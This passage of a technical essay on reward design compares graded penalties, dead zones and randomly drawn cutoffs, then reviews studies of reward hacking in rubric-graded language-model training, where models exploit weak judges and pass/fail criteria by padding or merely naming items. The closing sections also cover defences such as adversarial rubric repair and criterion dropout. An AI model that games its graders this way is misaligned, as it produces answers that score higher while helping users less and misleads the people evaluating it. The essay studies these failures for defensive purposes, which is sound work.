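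Training on the official score raised progress but made collisions and time-to-collision failures more common. The layered reward raised progress by the same amount without making either more common, and it also led to a higher official score than training on that score directly.

The comparison does not show how much of this came from grading, because the layered reward also turns time-to-collision into a gate, whereas in PDMS a planner can trade it against progress. A third planner, trained with F and P but without S, would separate the two effects. Sun and colleagues also cap each margin, so extra distance beyond the cap earns nothing and their planner may settle at the cap. They report pass rates but not slack, so we can't tell whether it does.

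Including the distance to obstacles does help against tailgating, which the time-to-collision rule misses, because a small clearance can lower S.

A graded rule covers only the quantities the designer includes. RefineDrive's reward includes neither driving direction nor lane keeping, and on NAVSIM's extended metrics it had the second-lowest scores among seven planners for both (98.1 and 94.4). Without scores from before training, it isn't clear whether they fell during training or were already that low.

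### When a dead zone works better

The strongest evidence for keeping a flat region comes from a study of a drone that picks up objects with a hook. In *Autonomous Aerial Manipulation via Contextual Contrastive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Lan and colleagues (2026) penalized abrupt changes in the drone's commands, but only the part of each change above a threshold. Engineers call the unpenalized range below the threshold a *dead zone*. The researchers compared this penalty with one that applied to every change, using a simulated object-hooking task.

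| Penalty weight | With a dead zone | Without a dead zone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Succeeded | Succeeded, but became unstable late in training |
| 0.2 | Succeeded | Failed |
| 2.0 | Succeeded | Failed |

The rewards for hooking had a combined weight of 0.6, so the penalty could easily outweigh them at its highest weight. Without a dead zone, the drone kept its commands almost constant and never learned the task. Adding a dead zone let it move without penalty as long as each change in its commands was small enough.

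The speed example explains this difference. Once a penalty with a dead zone has enough weight to hold the learner at the corner, adding more weight changes nothing. Without a dead zone, the weight affects every movement, so the designer has to get it right. The dead zone therefore makes the penalty easier to tune, but also easy to exploit, because the learner clusters at the corner under any large weight. Jin and colleagues found that the threshold, unlike the weight, did affect behaviour, with lower thresholds leading to smoother commands.

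They penalized speed above 0.8 m/s in the same way. In real flights, the drone averaged 0.803 m/s with this penalty and 1.097 m/s without it. With the penalty, it still spent 30 percent of the flight above 0.9 m/s, so its speed varied widely, and the average may have landed near 0.8 by chance rather than because speeds clustered at the corner. A histogram of speeds would show whether they clustered there.

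For command changes, a dead zone seems the right choice, because small corrections do no harm and the drone cannot fly without them. A dead zone is harder to justify when harm rises throughout the permitted range, as it does with road speed. The experiment compared only linear penalties. A quadratic penalty is very small for small changes and might have avoided the failures without a corner.

### Trade-offs, slopes and verdicts

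One objection to graded rules is that they let a learner trade safety for other goals. Under the quadratic penalty, a vehicle in more of a hurry drives faster, and a designer may not want urgency to justify more risk. Crisp rules allow such trades too. PDMS lets a planner accept time-to-collision failures in exchange for progress, and the planner trained on it in Sun and colleagues' experiment moved in that direction. A gate with a large enough penalty prevents the planner from crossing the limit to gain progress, and a graded term can discourage small safety margins within the limit.

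The trade-off can also remain after the designer has set the reward. Sun and colleagues applied their layered reward to planners that had gone through different earlier training. The version that had not practised correcting its own failures scored 88.8 on progress and 94.1 on time-to-collision, while the full version scored 87.2 and 95.9. Although the reward ranks every safe plan above every unsafe one, a planner's final balance between progress and time-to-collision still depended on its earlier training.

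A graded rule also needs a slope, and perhaps nobody knows the right one. The size of the resulting error depends on the rule's shape. Suppose the true harm is ½(x − 8)² and b is 1, so the best speed is 9. The table shows how many points the designer loses with a wrong rule, measured as speed minus harm.

| Rule | Speed | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic charge, twice too steep | 8.5 | 0.125 |
| Quadratic charge, half as steep as it should be | 10 | 0.5 |
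| Cutoff at 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Linear charge from 8, w = 1.1 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Linear charge from 8, w = 0.9 | 15 | 18 |

Here a quadratic penalty that is off by a factor of two does no worse than the cutoff. A small error in a linear penalty can be disastrous, so a designer who uses one should make it much steeper than seems necessary or also keep a hard limit. These figures assume that the penalty has the same shape as the harm and starts at the right point.

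Data can sometimes suggest the shape of a graded rule. If WHO's figure for speed and fatal crashes applied to a single car, the risk would grow with roughly the fourth power of speed, rising smoothly through any legal limit. The designer would still have to decide how much risk a minute of travel time is worth. Setting a sharp cutoff involves a similar decision, though less visibly.

A third objection is that people often need a yes or no. A regulator has to approve or refuse a planner, and a score of 0.7 doesn't determine which. Some graded rules still give a yes or no. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) notes that in signal temporal logic, a positive robustness score means that the behaviour satisfies the rule, and the size of the score shows by how much. A fuzzy score or a sum of penalties has no natural zero separating passes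 from failures, because a good result on one quantity can hide a failure on another.

Designers can also train on a graded score and report a crisp one. Wang and colleagues trained on smooth voltage penalties but reported the share of time steps in which every voltage was within the band. This works as long as the reported figure does not feed back into training. If developers pick the trained version with the best pass rate, they again reward behaviour just inside the cutoff, even though no learner trained on that rate. Another way to combine the two is to draw the cutoff at random, so that each verdict is pass or fail but the average score changes gradually with the measured value.

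## Drawing the cutoff at random

A grader with a *randomized threshold* draws its cutoff from a probability distribution. A vehicle might face a limit of 8.3 on one drive and 9.7 on the next, and learn the limit only after choosing its speed. The learner cannot predict the cutoff, so it cannot reliably stop just inside it. But a learner that maximizes its average score needs only the odds of failing at each speed, and those odds can also change abruptly at a particular speed.

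### Why a random cutoff acts as a graded charge

Let F(x) be the probability that the cutoff lies below x, and let P be the penalty for exceeding it. A vehicle at speed x loses P if the cutoff turns out to be below x, and nothing otherwise. Its average penalty is therefore

P × (probability that the cutoff is below x) = P · F(x).

A grader that deducted P·F(x) without drawing a cutoff would give each speed the same average score as the grader that draws one, so the same speed would be best under both. This also holds for a noisy vehicle, because averaging over its actual speeds changes both scores equally. It requires only that the draw does not depend on the vehicle's behaviour and that the vehicle does not see the cutoff in advance.

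Conversely, a designer who wants a graded penalty C(x) can get the same average penalty from pass/fail verdicts by drawing the cutoff at random from the cumulative distribution F(x) = C(x)/P, where P is the penalty for failing. This works as long as C(x) starts at zero, never decreases and never exceeds P.

Suppose the vehicle earns b points per unit of speed, so that its average score is bx − P·F(x). If the cutoff has density f(x), driving slightly faster earns b and adds P·f(x) to the average penalty. An optimum strictly inside the range of possible cutoffs must satisfy

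P · f(x) = b,

and the density must be rising there. Where the density is falling, the same equation marks the worst speed in the neighbourhood, because each further unit of speed adds less risk than the last.

The table gives the best speed for an accurate vehicle with P = 20 under four distributions.

| Distribution of the cutoff | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 8 to 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
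| Density rising in a straight line from zero at 8, up to 10 | 8.05 | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| Normal, mean 10, standard deviation 0.5 | 8.68 | 8.82 | 8.98 |
| Mixed: 10 in nine draws out of ten, otherwise the rising density | 8.5 | 9 | 10 |

The uniform draw has a density of 0.5 between 8 and 10, so each extra unit of speed in that range adds 10 points of average penalty. No vehicle in the table gains that much per unit, so they all settle at 8, as they would under a fixed cutoff of 8. With the rising density, f(x) = (x − 8)/2, the added penalty is 10(x − 8) per unit of speed, so a vehicle that gains 1 point per unit settles at 8.1. Speeds now differ between vehicles, but only by 0.15, because the added penalty soon exceeds any vehicle's gain.

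A random cutoff therefore spreads behaviour out only if P·f(x) rises through the range of the learners' gains. The mixed draw meets this condition, since its added penalty grows from 0 at a speed of 8 to 2 at 10. Below 10, it reproduces the quadratic charge that spread the same vehicles between 8.5 and 10 in the previous section. The designer needs to know the learners' gains to choose the distribution, just as they would to set a graded charge.

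If the cutoff is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.5, an accurate vehicle settles at 8.82. A vehicle whose speed varies by the same standard deviation also settles at 8.82 when the cutoff is fixed at 10, because failing depends only on the difference between speed and cutoff. If both vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best speed falls to 8.44.

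Increasing the spread slows the vehicle only up to a point. With a standard deviation of 2, the best speed is 6.67. With 8, the risk of failing rises so slowly with speed that the vehicle drives at 15 regardless of the cutoff.

### Noisy training signals and attitudes to risk

The two graders have the same average score, but a random verdict varies from one drive to the next. Under the mixed draw, a vehicle at 9 fails 2.5 percent of its drives and loses 20 points each time, so its penalty averages 0.5 points with a standard deviation of 3.1. At 9.5, it would average 8.375 points instead of 8.5. A learner needs about 8,000 drives at each speed to tell these two averages apart by two standard errors. A grader that deducted 0.5 and 1.125 points directly would show the difference after one drive at each speed.

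The problem gets worse as failures become rarer. Tangri and Calliess show that when a training method records only whether each episode violated a limit, the variance of its estimate relative to the estimate grows without bound as the permitted violation rate approaches zero. In effect, only the failed episodes carry information, so 10,000 episodes with a 0.1 percent failure rate include only about ten informative ones.

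A random cutoff does not help a learner that differentiates the simulator, because each sample still has a slope of zero. The designer can fix this by giving the learner P·F(x) during training and using random verdicts only in evaluation, but then the learner is training on an ordinary graded rule.

Learners that optimize more than the average score also respond differently. Suppose a vehicle maximizes the average score of its worst tenth of drives. Under the mixed draw, failures would make up a quarter of that tenth at a speed of 9, so the vehicle would slow down to 8.1. Under the equivalent graded charge, every drive at 9 earns 8.5, so an accurate vehicle has no low-scoring drives to avoid and stays at 9. A random cutoff tuned for one kind of learner may therefore produce different behavior in another.

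### Trying again

Someone who cares only about the best result has the opposite attitude to risk, and a random cutoff rewards that attitude. Under the uniform draw, a vehicle at 9 fails half its attempts. If it gets ten attempts with independent draws and needs to pass only once, its chance of passing is 1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.999. With a fixed cutoff of 8, an accurate vehicle at 9 would fail all ten attempts.

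With k free attempts, the vehicle's chance of failing at speed x is F(x)ᵏ instead of F(x), because it fails only if its speed exceeds even the most lenient of the k cutoffs. Under the uniform draw, the vehicle's best speed is 8 with one attempt. With ten attempts and a penalty only when all of them fail, its best speed is 9.2, and it still passes more than 99 percent of the time.

A developer can exploit a random cutoff without intending to. Suppose a developer trains ten planners that all drive at 9, tests each on 20 drives under the uniform draw and submits the one with the best record. Each planner has a true pass rate of 50 percent, but the best will typically pass 13 or 14 of its 20 drives. A grader can limit the effect by averaging over all attempts instead of keeping the best, or by reusing the same draw whenever a developer resubmits the same candidate.

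### When to draw

How often the grader draws the cutoff matters as much as the distribution it draws from. The table compares three choices for a vehicle that always drives at 9, with the cutoff drawn uniformly between 8 and 10.

| The grader draws | Result at a speed of 9 | What the learner can gain from |
|---|---|---|
| At each of 100 steps, and one failed step fails the drive | Fails practically every drive | Retreating almost to 8 |
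| Once per drive | Fails half of its drives | Retrying |
| Once per candidate | Passes every drive or fails every drive | Finding its own cutoff |

If the grader draws a new cutoff at every step, the outcome depends on the strictest of 100 cutoffs. Under the mixed draw, this would lower the best speed from 9 to 8.01. The designer can avoid this by also dividing the penalty by 100, from 20 to 0.2 per failed step. The average penalty for a drive at 9 is then still 0.5, but the draws average out within the drive. The standard deviation therefore falls from 3.1 to 0.3, which makes this version of a random cutoff better for training.

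If the cutoff is drawn once for a whole drive, the grader should hide both the cutoff and its verdicts until the drive ends. Otherwise, the vehicle can speed up gradually until it fails. If the penalty applies only once per drive, the vehicle can then drive at 15 the rest of the way without further penalty.

Drawing the cutoff once per candidate prevents a candidate from retrying until it gets a lenient one, but a candidate that can test itself repeatedly can still search for its cutoff. It can locate a cutoff between 8 and 10 to within 0.016 in seven tests by trying the middle of the remaining range each time. A learner trained against a single draw will also settle just inside its cutoff. Pooled results from ten learners with different cutoffs would show a broad spread of speeds even though each learner's speeds clustered near its own cutoff, so an auditor should plot each system separately.

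A cutoff can change over time without being random. *Safety Modulation* (2025) starts training with a loose cost limit and tightens it on a fixed schedule, so that the learner can explore before it has to be safe. By the end of training, the limit is fixed.

### Random rules against strategic candidates

The theory of random cutoffs comes mainly from strategic classification, in which candidates change their features to pass a published rule. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) studies candidates with a single feature, such as a test score. The grader publishes the probability of acceptance at each value, and a candidate moves to another value only if the increase in that probability exceeds the cost of moving. If the probabilities rise with the feature, publishing them is equivalent to publishing a distribution of cutoffs, as in the speed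 example.

Their simplest example has two feature values, 1 and 2, with half of the candidates at each. Only those at 2 deserve to pass, and the effort of moving from 1 to 2 is equal in value to a 0.5 chance of passing. Under any fixed rule the grader is right half the time, because if it accepts only those at 2, everyone at 1 moves there. If it instead accepts everyone at 2 and a random half of those at 1, moving raises a candidate's chance of passing by 0.5, which is no more than the effort is worth. Everyone then stays put, and the grader is right 75 percent of the time.

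Hardt and colleagues raise the cutoff, which is impossible here because there is no value above 2. Where a higher cutoff is possible, it makes some qualified candidates spend effort to pass. Braverman and Garg subtract that effort from accuracy and call the result *efficiency*. They prove that, under mild conditions on the effort moving takes, some rule with the highest possible efficiency gives nobody a reason to move, because its acceptance probability never rises faster than the effort required.

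In one of their examples, candidates have values from 1 to 100, those at 50 or above are qualified, and each step up takes 1/3 of a unit off a candidate's payoff. A fixed cutoff of 52 sorts everyone correctly, but the candidates at 50 and 51 lose 2/3 and 1/3 reaching it, a total of 1. If the rule instead accepts candidates at 49 a third of the time, at 50 two thirds of the time, and at 51 or above always, nobody moves. This rule makes 2/3 of an error on average, compared with the loss of 1 under the fixed cutoff, so it is slightly more efficient.

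For a speed limit, the designer wants nearly the opposite. Driving slower has real value, so the slope has to be steep enough to make the vehicle slow down.

Geary and Gouk (2026), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, extend the idea to any number of features and any type of classifier. The grader publishes a set of classifiers with their probabilities and draws a new one for each decision. The best random rule can never be worse than the best fixed one, since a fixed rule is a distribution with all its weight on one classifier. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so a candidate whom both of two equally likely classifiers reject gains 1 on average by passing one of them and 2 by passing both. Three mechanisms then reduce gaming:

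- *Dilution*: A candidate could afford to game either classifier, but gaming both costs too much. It games one and passes half the time instead of always.
- *Deterrence*: Gaming one classifier costs between 1 and 2. That would be worthwhile for certain acceptance but not for a half chance, so the candidate does nothing.
- *Settling*: One of the classifiers already accepts the candidate. Winning over the other would add only 1, so a candidate for whom this costs more stays put.

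All three also affect candidates who deserve to pass, so mixing helps only if the unqualified outnumber the qualified among those it affects.

Geary and Gouk illustrate dilution with a cluster of unqualified candidates between two clusters of qualified ones. The grader misjudges 61 percent of candidates with a single cutoff, and 50 percent when it draws one of two cutoffs with equal probability. Rejecting everyone would do just as well, because half the candidates are qualified, so the example shows how dilution works but doesn't provide a useful rule. In a second example, unqualified candidates surround a cluster of qualified ones, and deterrence cuts the error rate from 43 to 34 percent.

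They also tested mixtures of two decision trees on data about house prices, credit and card fraud. At the most favourable gaming cost for each dataset, mixing raised accuracy by 0.15, 0.08 and 0.13 over the best single tree. The gains appeared only at intermediate costs. When the cost is very high nobody games the rule, and when it is very low everybody passes whatever the rule, so mixing doesn't help in either case. At one cost in the credit data, the mixture did slightly worse than the single tree. Using more than two trees added little.

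The best mixtures combine classifiers that are each accurate but that candidates must game in different ways. Two cutoffs for the same speed can be gamed in the same way, since a vehicle that slows down enough for the stricter one passes both. A driving grader that picked at random between different comfort checks, such as jerk and consistency between successive plans, would be closer to what Geary and Gouk studied. So would Rubric Dropout, a method for language models covered in the next section.

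### Secret rules and learners with many rollouts

Geary and Gouk tested whether keeping a fixed rule secret gives the same protection when candidates share their results. Each candidate reports its features and the verdict, and later candidates use these reports, 5 percent of which are wrong, to work out which of six possible trees is in use.

At first, keeping the tree secret worked at least as well as publishing the mixture. On the card fraud data, however, the secret tree's accuracy fell within 100 reports to that of a fully known tree, which was below the mixture's. The mixture kept its advantage because candidates who know the odds still can't predict which tree the grader will draw next. In a variant where candidates game only if they can satisfy every tree that could still be the secret one, observing results was not enough to identify the tree on two of the three datasets until 5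 percent of the candidates deliberately tested the points where the trees' decisions differ.

A learner in training resembles such a pool of observers. In one robot experiment discussed below, 4,096 simulated robots run in parallel and contribute nearly 100,000 steps to each update of a single policy. Each robot experiences only its own steps, but the policy learns from all of them. Training would soon reveal a secret fixed cutoff within the range of speeds that the robots try.

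Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, show that a learner can also recover a secret rule that is random. Their model describes an observer, such as a passenger in a self-driving car, who gradually loses patience and may stop the drive at any step. Each action adds a hidden amount to a running total, and the probability of a stop rises with that total along an S-shaped curve. The learner sees only whether a stop happened, but it also learns from steps without one. For finitely many states and actions, the error in each estimated amount shrinks with the square root of the number of times the learner has tried that action in that state, so halving the error takes four times as many tries. Estimation is hardest where a stop is almost certain or almost impossible, because another bad action then barely changes the probability.

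Hiding the measured quantity doesn't keep learners away from a limit either. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), learners had to infer a cost from preferences instead of observing it. With a cost limit of 20, their average costs on three simulated running robots were 17.8 to 20.3, compared with 19.5 to 20.8 for learners given the true cost.

The comparison with pooled observers is imperfect. Geary and Gouk's candidates calculate their best response to everything they know, while most learners only make small changes that seem to raise the score. A population of candidates also covers a wide range of features, whereas a learner's trials stay close to its current behaviour. If those trials never cross the threshold, the learner can miss the rule entirely, as in the earlier example of a vehicle that starts above the cutoff. Secrecy can also still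 work if the grader uses the cutoff only once, in a final evaluation, and developers cannot resubmit, because the learner then gets no feedback from it.

### The nearest tests in continuous control

No published experiment appears to have trained a continuous-control learner on randomly drawn cutoffs and measured where its behaviour settles. The closest work uses random stopping. In *CaT* (2024), Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues trained a four-legged robot with more than 60 constraints on quantities such as joint torque, contact force and posture. When the robot breaks a constraint, it loses all its future reward with a probability that grows in proportion to the size of the violation, up to a maximum.

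Losing the reward with a probability proportional to the excess is the same as drawing a cutoff uniformly between the limit and some higher value, and ending the reward if the robot exceeds it. But the training code never draws a cutoff. Chane-Sane and colleagues point out that the random event and its probability have the same average effect, so they multiply the rewards by the probability of continuing. The robot therefore trains on a graded penalty with a corner at the limit, and the theory predicts clustering there whenever the limit is active.

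On flat ground in simulation, this method earned an average reward of 683 and broke the torque limit 0.5 percent of the time. A rival method with penalties earned 593 and broke it 8 percent of the time. A crisp version, which ended all future reward at any violation, earned nothing. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that an untrained robot always breaks some constraint, so it never receives a reward to learn from. A version that kept the proportional rule but set the maximum probability to 1 for every constraint also earned nothing, so grading alone was not sufficient. The experiment compares crisp rules with graded ones of different strengths, but doesn't test whether drawing at random adds anything.

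Later work also replaces the random draw with its average. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) uses the same method and notes that a maximum cutoff probability below 1 lets the learner recover from a violation instead of being cut off at the first one. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) work out what such methods optimize. At each step, their method multiplies the learner's current and future reward by e^(−λc), where c is the total violation. With their final setting of λ = 0.2, a violation of 1 reduces the reward from that step on by 18 percent.

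They prove that this corresponds to maximizing reward while keeping the probability of surviving to a random end time above some level. In their largest test, a simulated human with 90 muscles reached its most natural gait after 21 million steps, compared with 90 million for an established method. The two gaits were about equally realistic. The method discourages violations without forbidding them. On one navigation task with a conventional cost budget, one of their two learners either exceeded the budget or lost most of its reward, depending on λ.

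Unlike a fixed penalty, random stopping takes away the learner's future reward, so P changes from moment to moment. Shortly before a fixed end of an episode, little reward remains, so the learner loses little by breaking the limit. If the future reward is negative, for example because the vehicle mostly incurs penalties for energy use, the learner benefits from stopping and has a reason to break the limit on purpose. Chane-Sane and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative, and Milosevic and colleagues add a constant to the reward on tasks where it can be negative.

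A simple, direct test would be to train one group of learners on a random cutoff and another on the equivalent penalty P·F(x), then compare their distributions of slack. Both groups should end up behaving the same way, because the best policy is the same in each case, but training should be slower and noisier under the random cutoff. If their final behaviour differed, the cause would have to be the training method.

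### Identical behaviour, different verdicts

The most obvious objection to a random cutoff is that it treats like cases differently. Under the uniform draw, two identical planners that drive at 9 would get opposite verdicts in half of all single tests. This harms nobody in training, and it hardly matters in a benchmark with 10,000 independently drawn scenes, where chance moves each planner's pass rate by only about half a percentage point. It matters most when a single verdict decides whether a company may sell its planner or a person gets a loan. Braverman and Garg note that the law sometimes requires identical outcomes for applicants with identical features.

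Geary and Gouk reply that the realistic alternative is also unfair, because a grader who sets a fixed cutoff strict enough to deter gaming knowingly rejects some qualified candidates, often those least able to game it. They add that the grader can publish the whole distribution of cutoffs, unlike a secret rule. This defence is stronger for loans and admissions than for machines, where a designer can usually get the same incentives from a graded score without treating identical cases differently.

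Random verdicts are also harder to contest. A developer whose planner failed at 9 learns only that the draw was, say, 8.7, and can't check whether the grader really drew that number or picked it afterwards. The grader may also gain by cheating. Braverman and Garg prove that whenever a random rule is more accurate than every fixed one, the grader could do even better by breaking its promise to use that rule once the candidates have responded. In their two-value example, nobody moves under the random rule, so the grader could reject everyone at 1 and be right every time. If candidates expected this, they would start gaming again. A training grader can easily keep the promise because the draw is part of the code. For a regulator, Geary and Gouk suggest audited or publicly verifiable randomness.

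Braverman and Garg propose keeping the cutoff fixed and making the measurement noisy. Candidates with the same reading then get the same verdict, but none can control the reading exactly, so the incentives resemble those of a random cutoff. In their model, noise can also help a minority that finds gaming easier or harder than the majority does. A single cutoff on exact measurements is less accurate for the minority in either case, but with enough noise nobody games, and the grader is equally accurate for both groups. This works only if candidates can't repeat the test and submit their best reading, which would give them the same advantage as retrying a random cutoff.

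Random cutoffs are also a poor fit for limits that mark real danger, because the draw can land above the limit. If a tyre loses grip at 10 and the cutoff is drawn at 11, a vehicle that is about to skid could pass. The mixed draw avoids this because it never exceeds 10. Every vehicle that passes is within the true limit, and chance only decides which drives face a stricter one.

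## Pass/fail rubrics scored by a judge model

Many recent experiments on learners that exploit pass/fail rules concern language models. In *rubric-based reinforcement learning*, a language model answers a prompt and a second model, the *judge*, marks each item on a list of criteria as met or unmet. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. These learners choose text rather than continuous actions, but as in control, each criterion is a cutoff, and effort beyond it adds no reward. We can't measure how far a paragraph of medical advice exceeds a criterion, so the experiments can't show how close to a threshold a controller would settle. They do show what happens when a grader adds up many pass/fail verdicts, as driving scores often do.

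The usual reward is

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … ),

where w is a criterion's weight and s is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the example of a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points. Listing urgent warning signs earns 10 points, saying that the pain followed an accident earns 8, and mentioning whiplash or muscle strain earns 7. An answer that leaves out the warning signs but includes the other two points therefore scores higher than one that does the reverse.

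Most of these experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training shifts it toward those that score above the group's average. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group.

### What a yes-or-no verdict discards

A rubric score can mislead because the cutoff discards information, the judge misapplies a criterion, or the rubric omits something important. Each problem needs a different fix.

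Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measured how much information the cutoff discards. Their judge produced a continuous score for each criterion, based on how much more probable it found "yes" than "no". On a dataset with known correct verdicts, these scores ranked all the answers correctly in 75.3 percent of groups. When the researchers reduced the same scores to yes or no, the share fell to 31.4 percent, partly because many answers tied. The result doesn't show that judges can grade by degree, because the continuous score measures the judge's confidence, not how well the answer meets the criterion. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe criteria with several levels as a middle ground between coarse checklists and free-text critiques.

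A low cutoff also rewards doing the minimum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited an untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. In science, where criteria ask for things like a derivation, 195 of 300 such edits left the reward unchanged. Naming an item without discussing it is the closest counterpart in text to stopping just inside a limit, although the experiment measured the incentive and not a trained model's behaviour.

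### Judges that credit unmet criteria

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the judge's errors from the rubric's omissions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on medical and science questions, with separate runs in each subject for a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models then re-marked the answers against the same rubrics. These reference judges agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another on similar benchmarks, though their marks are not ground truth.

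At regular checkpoints, the researchers checked the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit, and counted a credit as wrong if all three reference judges rejected it. The table gives the share of new credits that were wrong.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

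The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but both made the same kinds. In 36 percent of cases, the criterion required several things and the judge passed an answer that met only some of them. In 35 percent, the judge credited something the answer only implied or left out, and in 29 percent it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic.

On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its improvement. In a control task, an inaccurate sensor corresponds to a weak judge. An auditor could apply the same test by using a better instrument to re-measure only the behaviour that has recently begun to pass.

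### Rubrics that leave things out

An accurate judge doesn't help if the rubric omits what matters. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three frontier models compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge with those from the untrained model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent without it. On the 432 of 500 prompts where neither comparison was a tie, the figures were 86 and 82 percent.

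The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7. Training nearly tripled the length of answers and raised the average completeness rating by 1.07, but it lowered the average ratings for factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

One possible reason is that the rubrics gave little weight to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2 percent of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, while only 8.6 percent rewarded the absence of errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. This evidence is correlational because nobody retrained the model on a more balanced rubric. Each setting also had only one training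 run.

A designer can look for omissions before training. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model try to write bad answers that earn full marks, and then repair the rubric whenever one succeeds. For example, a rubric that only checks whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that also places Paris in Asia. Repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for rubrics a model wrote in one go. Training with them also produced the best model in 13 of 15 comparisons. The same search would suit a driving grader, with an optimizer looking for dangerous plans that pass every rule.

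### Removing criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random part of the rubric's criteria at each training step, without changing the rubric's wording. The judge scores all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. At least three criteria always remain, and evaluation uses the full rubric. The method is meant to keep a trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy list, from earning a reward at every step.

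They trained three sizes of the Qwen3 model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge scored the models' answers on HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. The table gives model sizes in billions of parameters and the stronger judge's average score, in percent, over steps 400 to 600.

| Size | Medicine, no dropout | 30% | 50% | Science, no dropout | 30% | 50% |
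|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

In medicine, Yang and colleagues also tried dropout rates of 20, 40 and 60 percent with the largest model. The first two helped slightly, but 60 percent lowered the score to 27.7, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes a good answer. Dropout hardly affected the reward on the full training rubric.

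Dropout's gains come from a slower decline after the peak. In science, the largest model peaked at 67.5 without dropout and then lost 21.5 points. With dropout, it peaked slightly higher and lost 16 to 18 points. Stopping at the peak would have produced a better model than continuing with dropout, but finding the peak required a judge that costs 20 times as much per word. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no judge. They show the model the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how much the answers' probability under the model falls when the rubric is removed. In all four of their main runs, this drop was smallest within 100 steps of the reference score's peak.

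Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which weaken dropout. If three criteria test the same thing and each has a 50 percent chance of being removed, all three are removed together only 12.5 percent of the time. *Block Dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and removes each group as a unit. In Yang and colleagues' comparisons, it scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout.

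Nearly all these figures come from single training runs, so some of the gains may be due to chance. The one exception is the medium-sized medical model with 50 percent dropout, which Yang and colleagues trained twice. It scored 26.2 the first time and 23.1 the second, which is no better than the 23.2 it scored without dropout. Block Dropout's largest gain, 2.8 points, is measured against that weaker second run. The science gains for the largest model, 6.4 and 7.0 points, are harder to attribute to chance.

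It is also unclear why dropout works. Removing half the criteria halves every answer's average lead over its group, but GRPO's rescaling cancels the change, so the average incentive stays the same, as it does with a random cutoff. Any effect must therefore come from noise. Suppose one answer leads its group by 10 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of ten. With half the criteria removed at random, both lead by 5 points on average, but the standard deviation is 5 for the first and 1.6 for the second. The model might therefore learn broad improvements more reliably than tricks aimed at one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not an established mechanism.

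### Counting criteria only in groups

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to the weighted sum, which lets a model make up for a missed critical criterion by meeting easier ones. Its remedy, ProRubric, sorts a checklist into two to five groups before training, and an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a *failure clause*, which names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the group whatever else the answer contains. In the car accident example, the 32 criteria become four groups worth 59, 118, 36 and 20 points. An answer that doesn't send the user for urgent care loses the whole first group, a quarter of the total.

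Grouping makes an improvement on one criterion worth little when the model rarely meets the others in the group, and much more when it usually meets them. Suppose a group has four criteria worth 1 point each, and the model meets each criterion independently of the others. Under a sum, raising the chance of meeting one criterion from 0 to 1 always adds 1 point. Under grouping, it adds 4 points multiplied by the chance that the model meets the other three. The gain is 0.11 points if the model meets each of those 30 percent of the time, and 2.9 points if it meets each 90 percent of the time.

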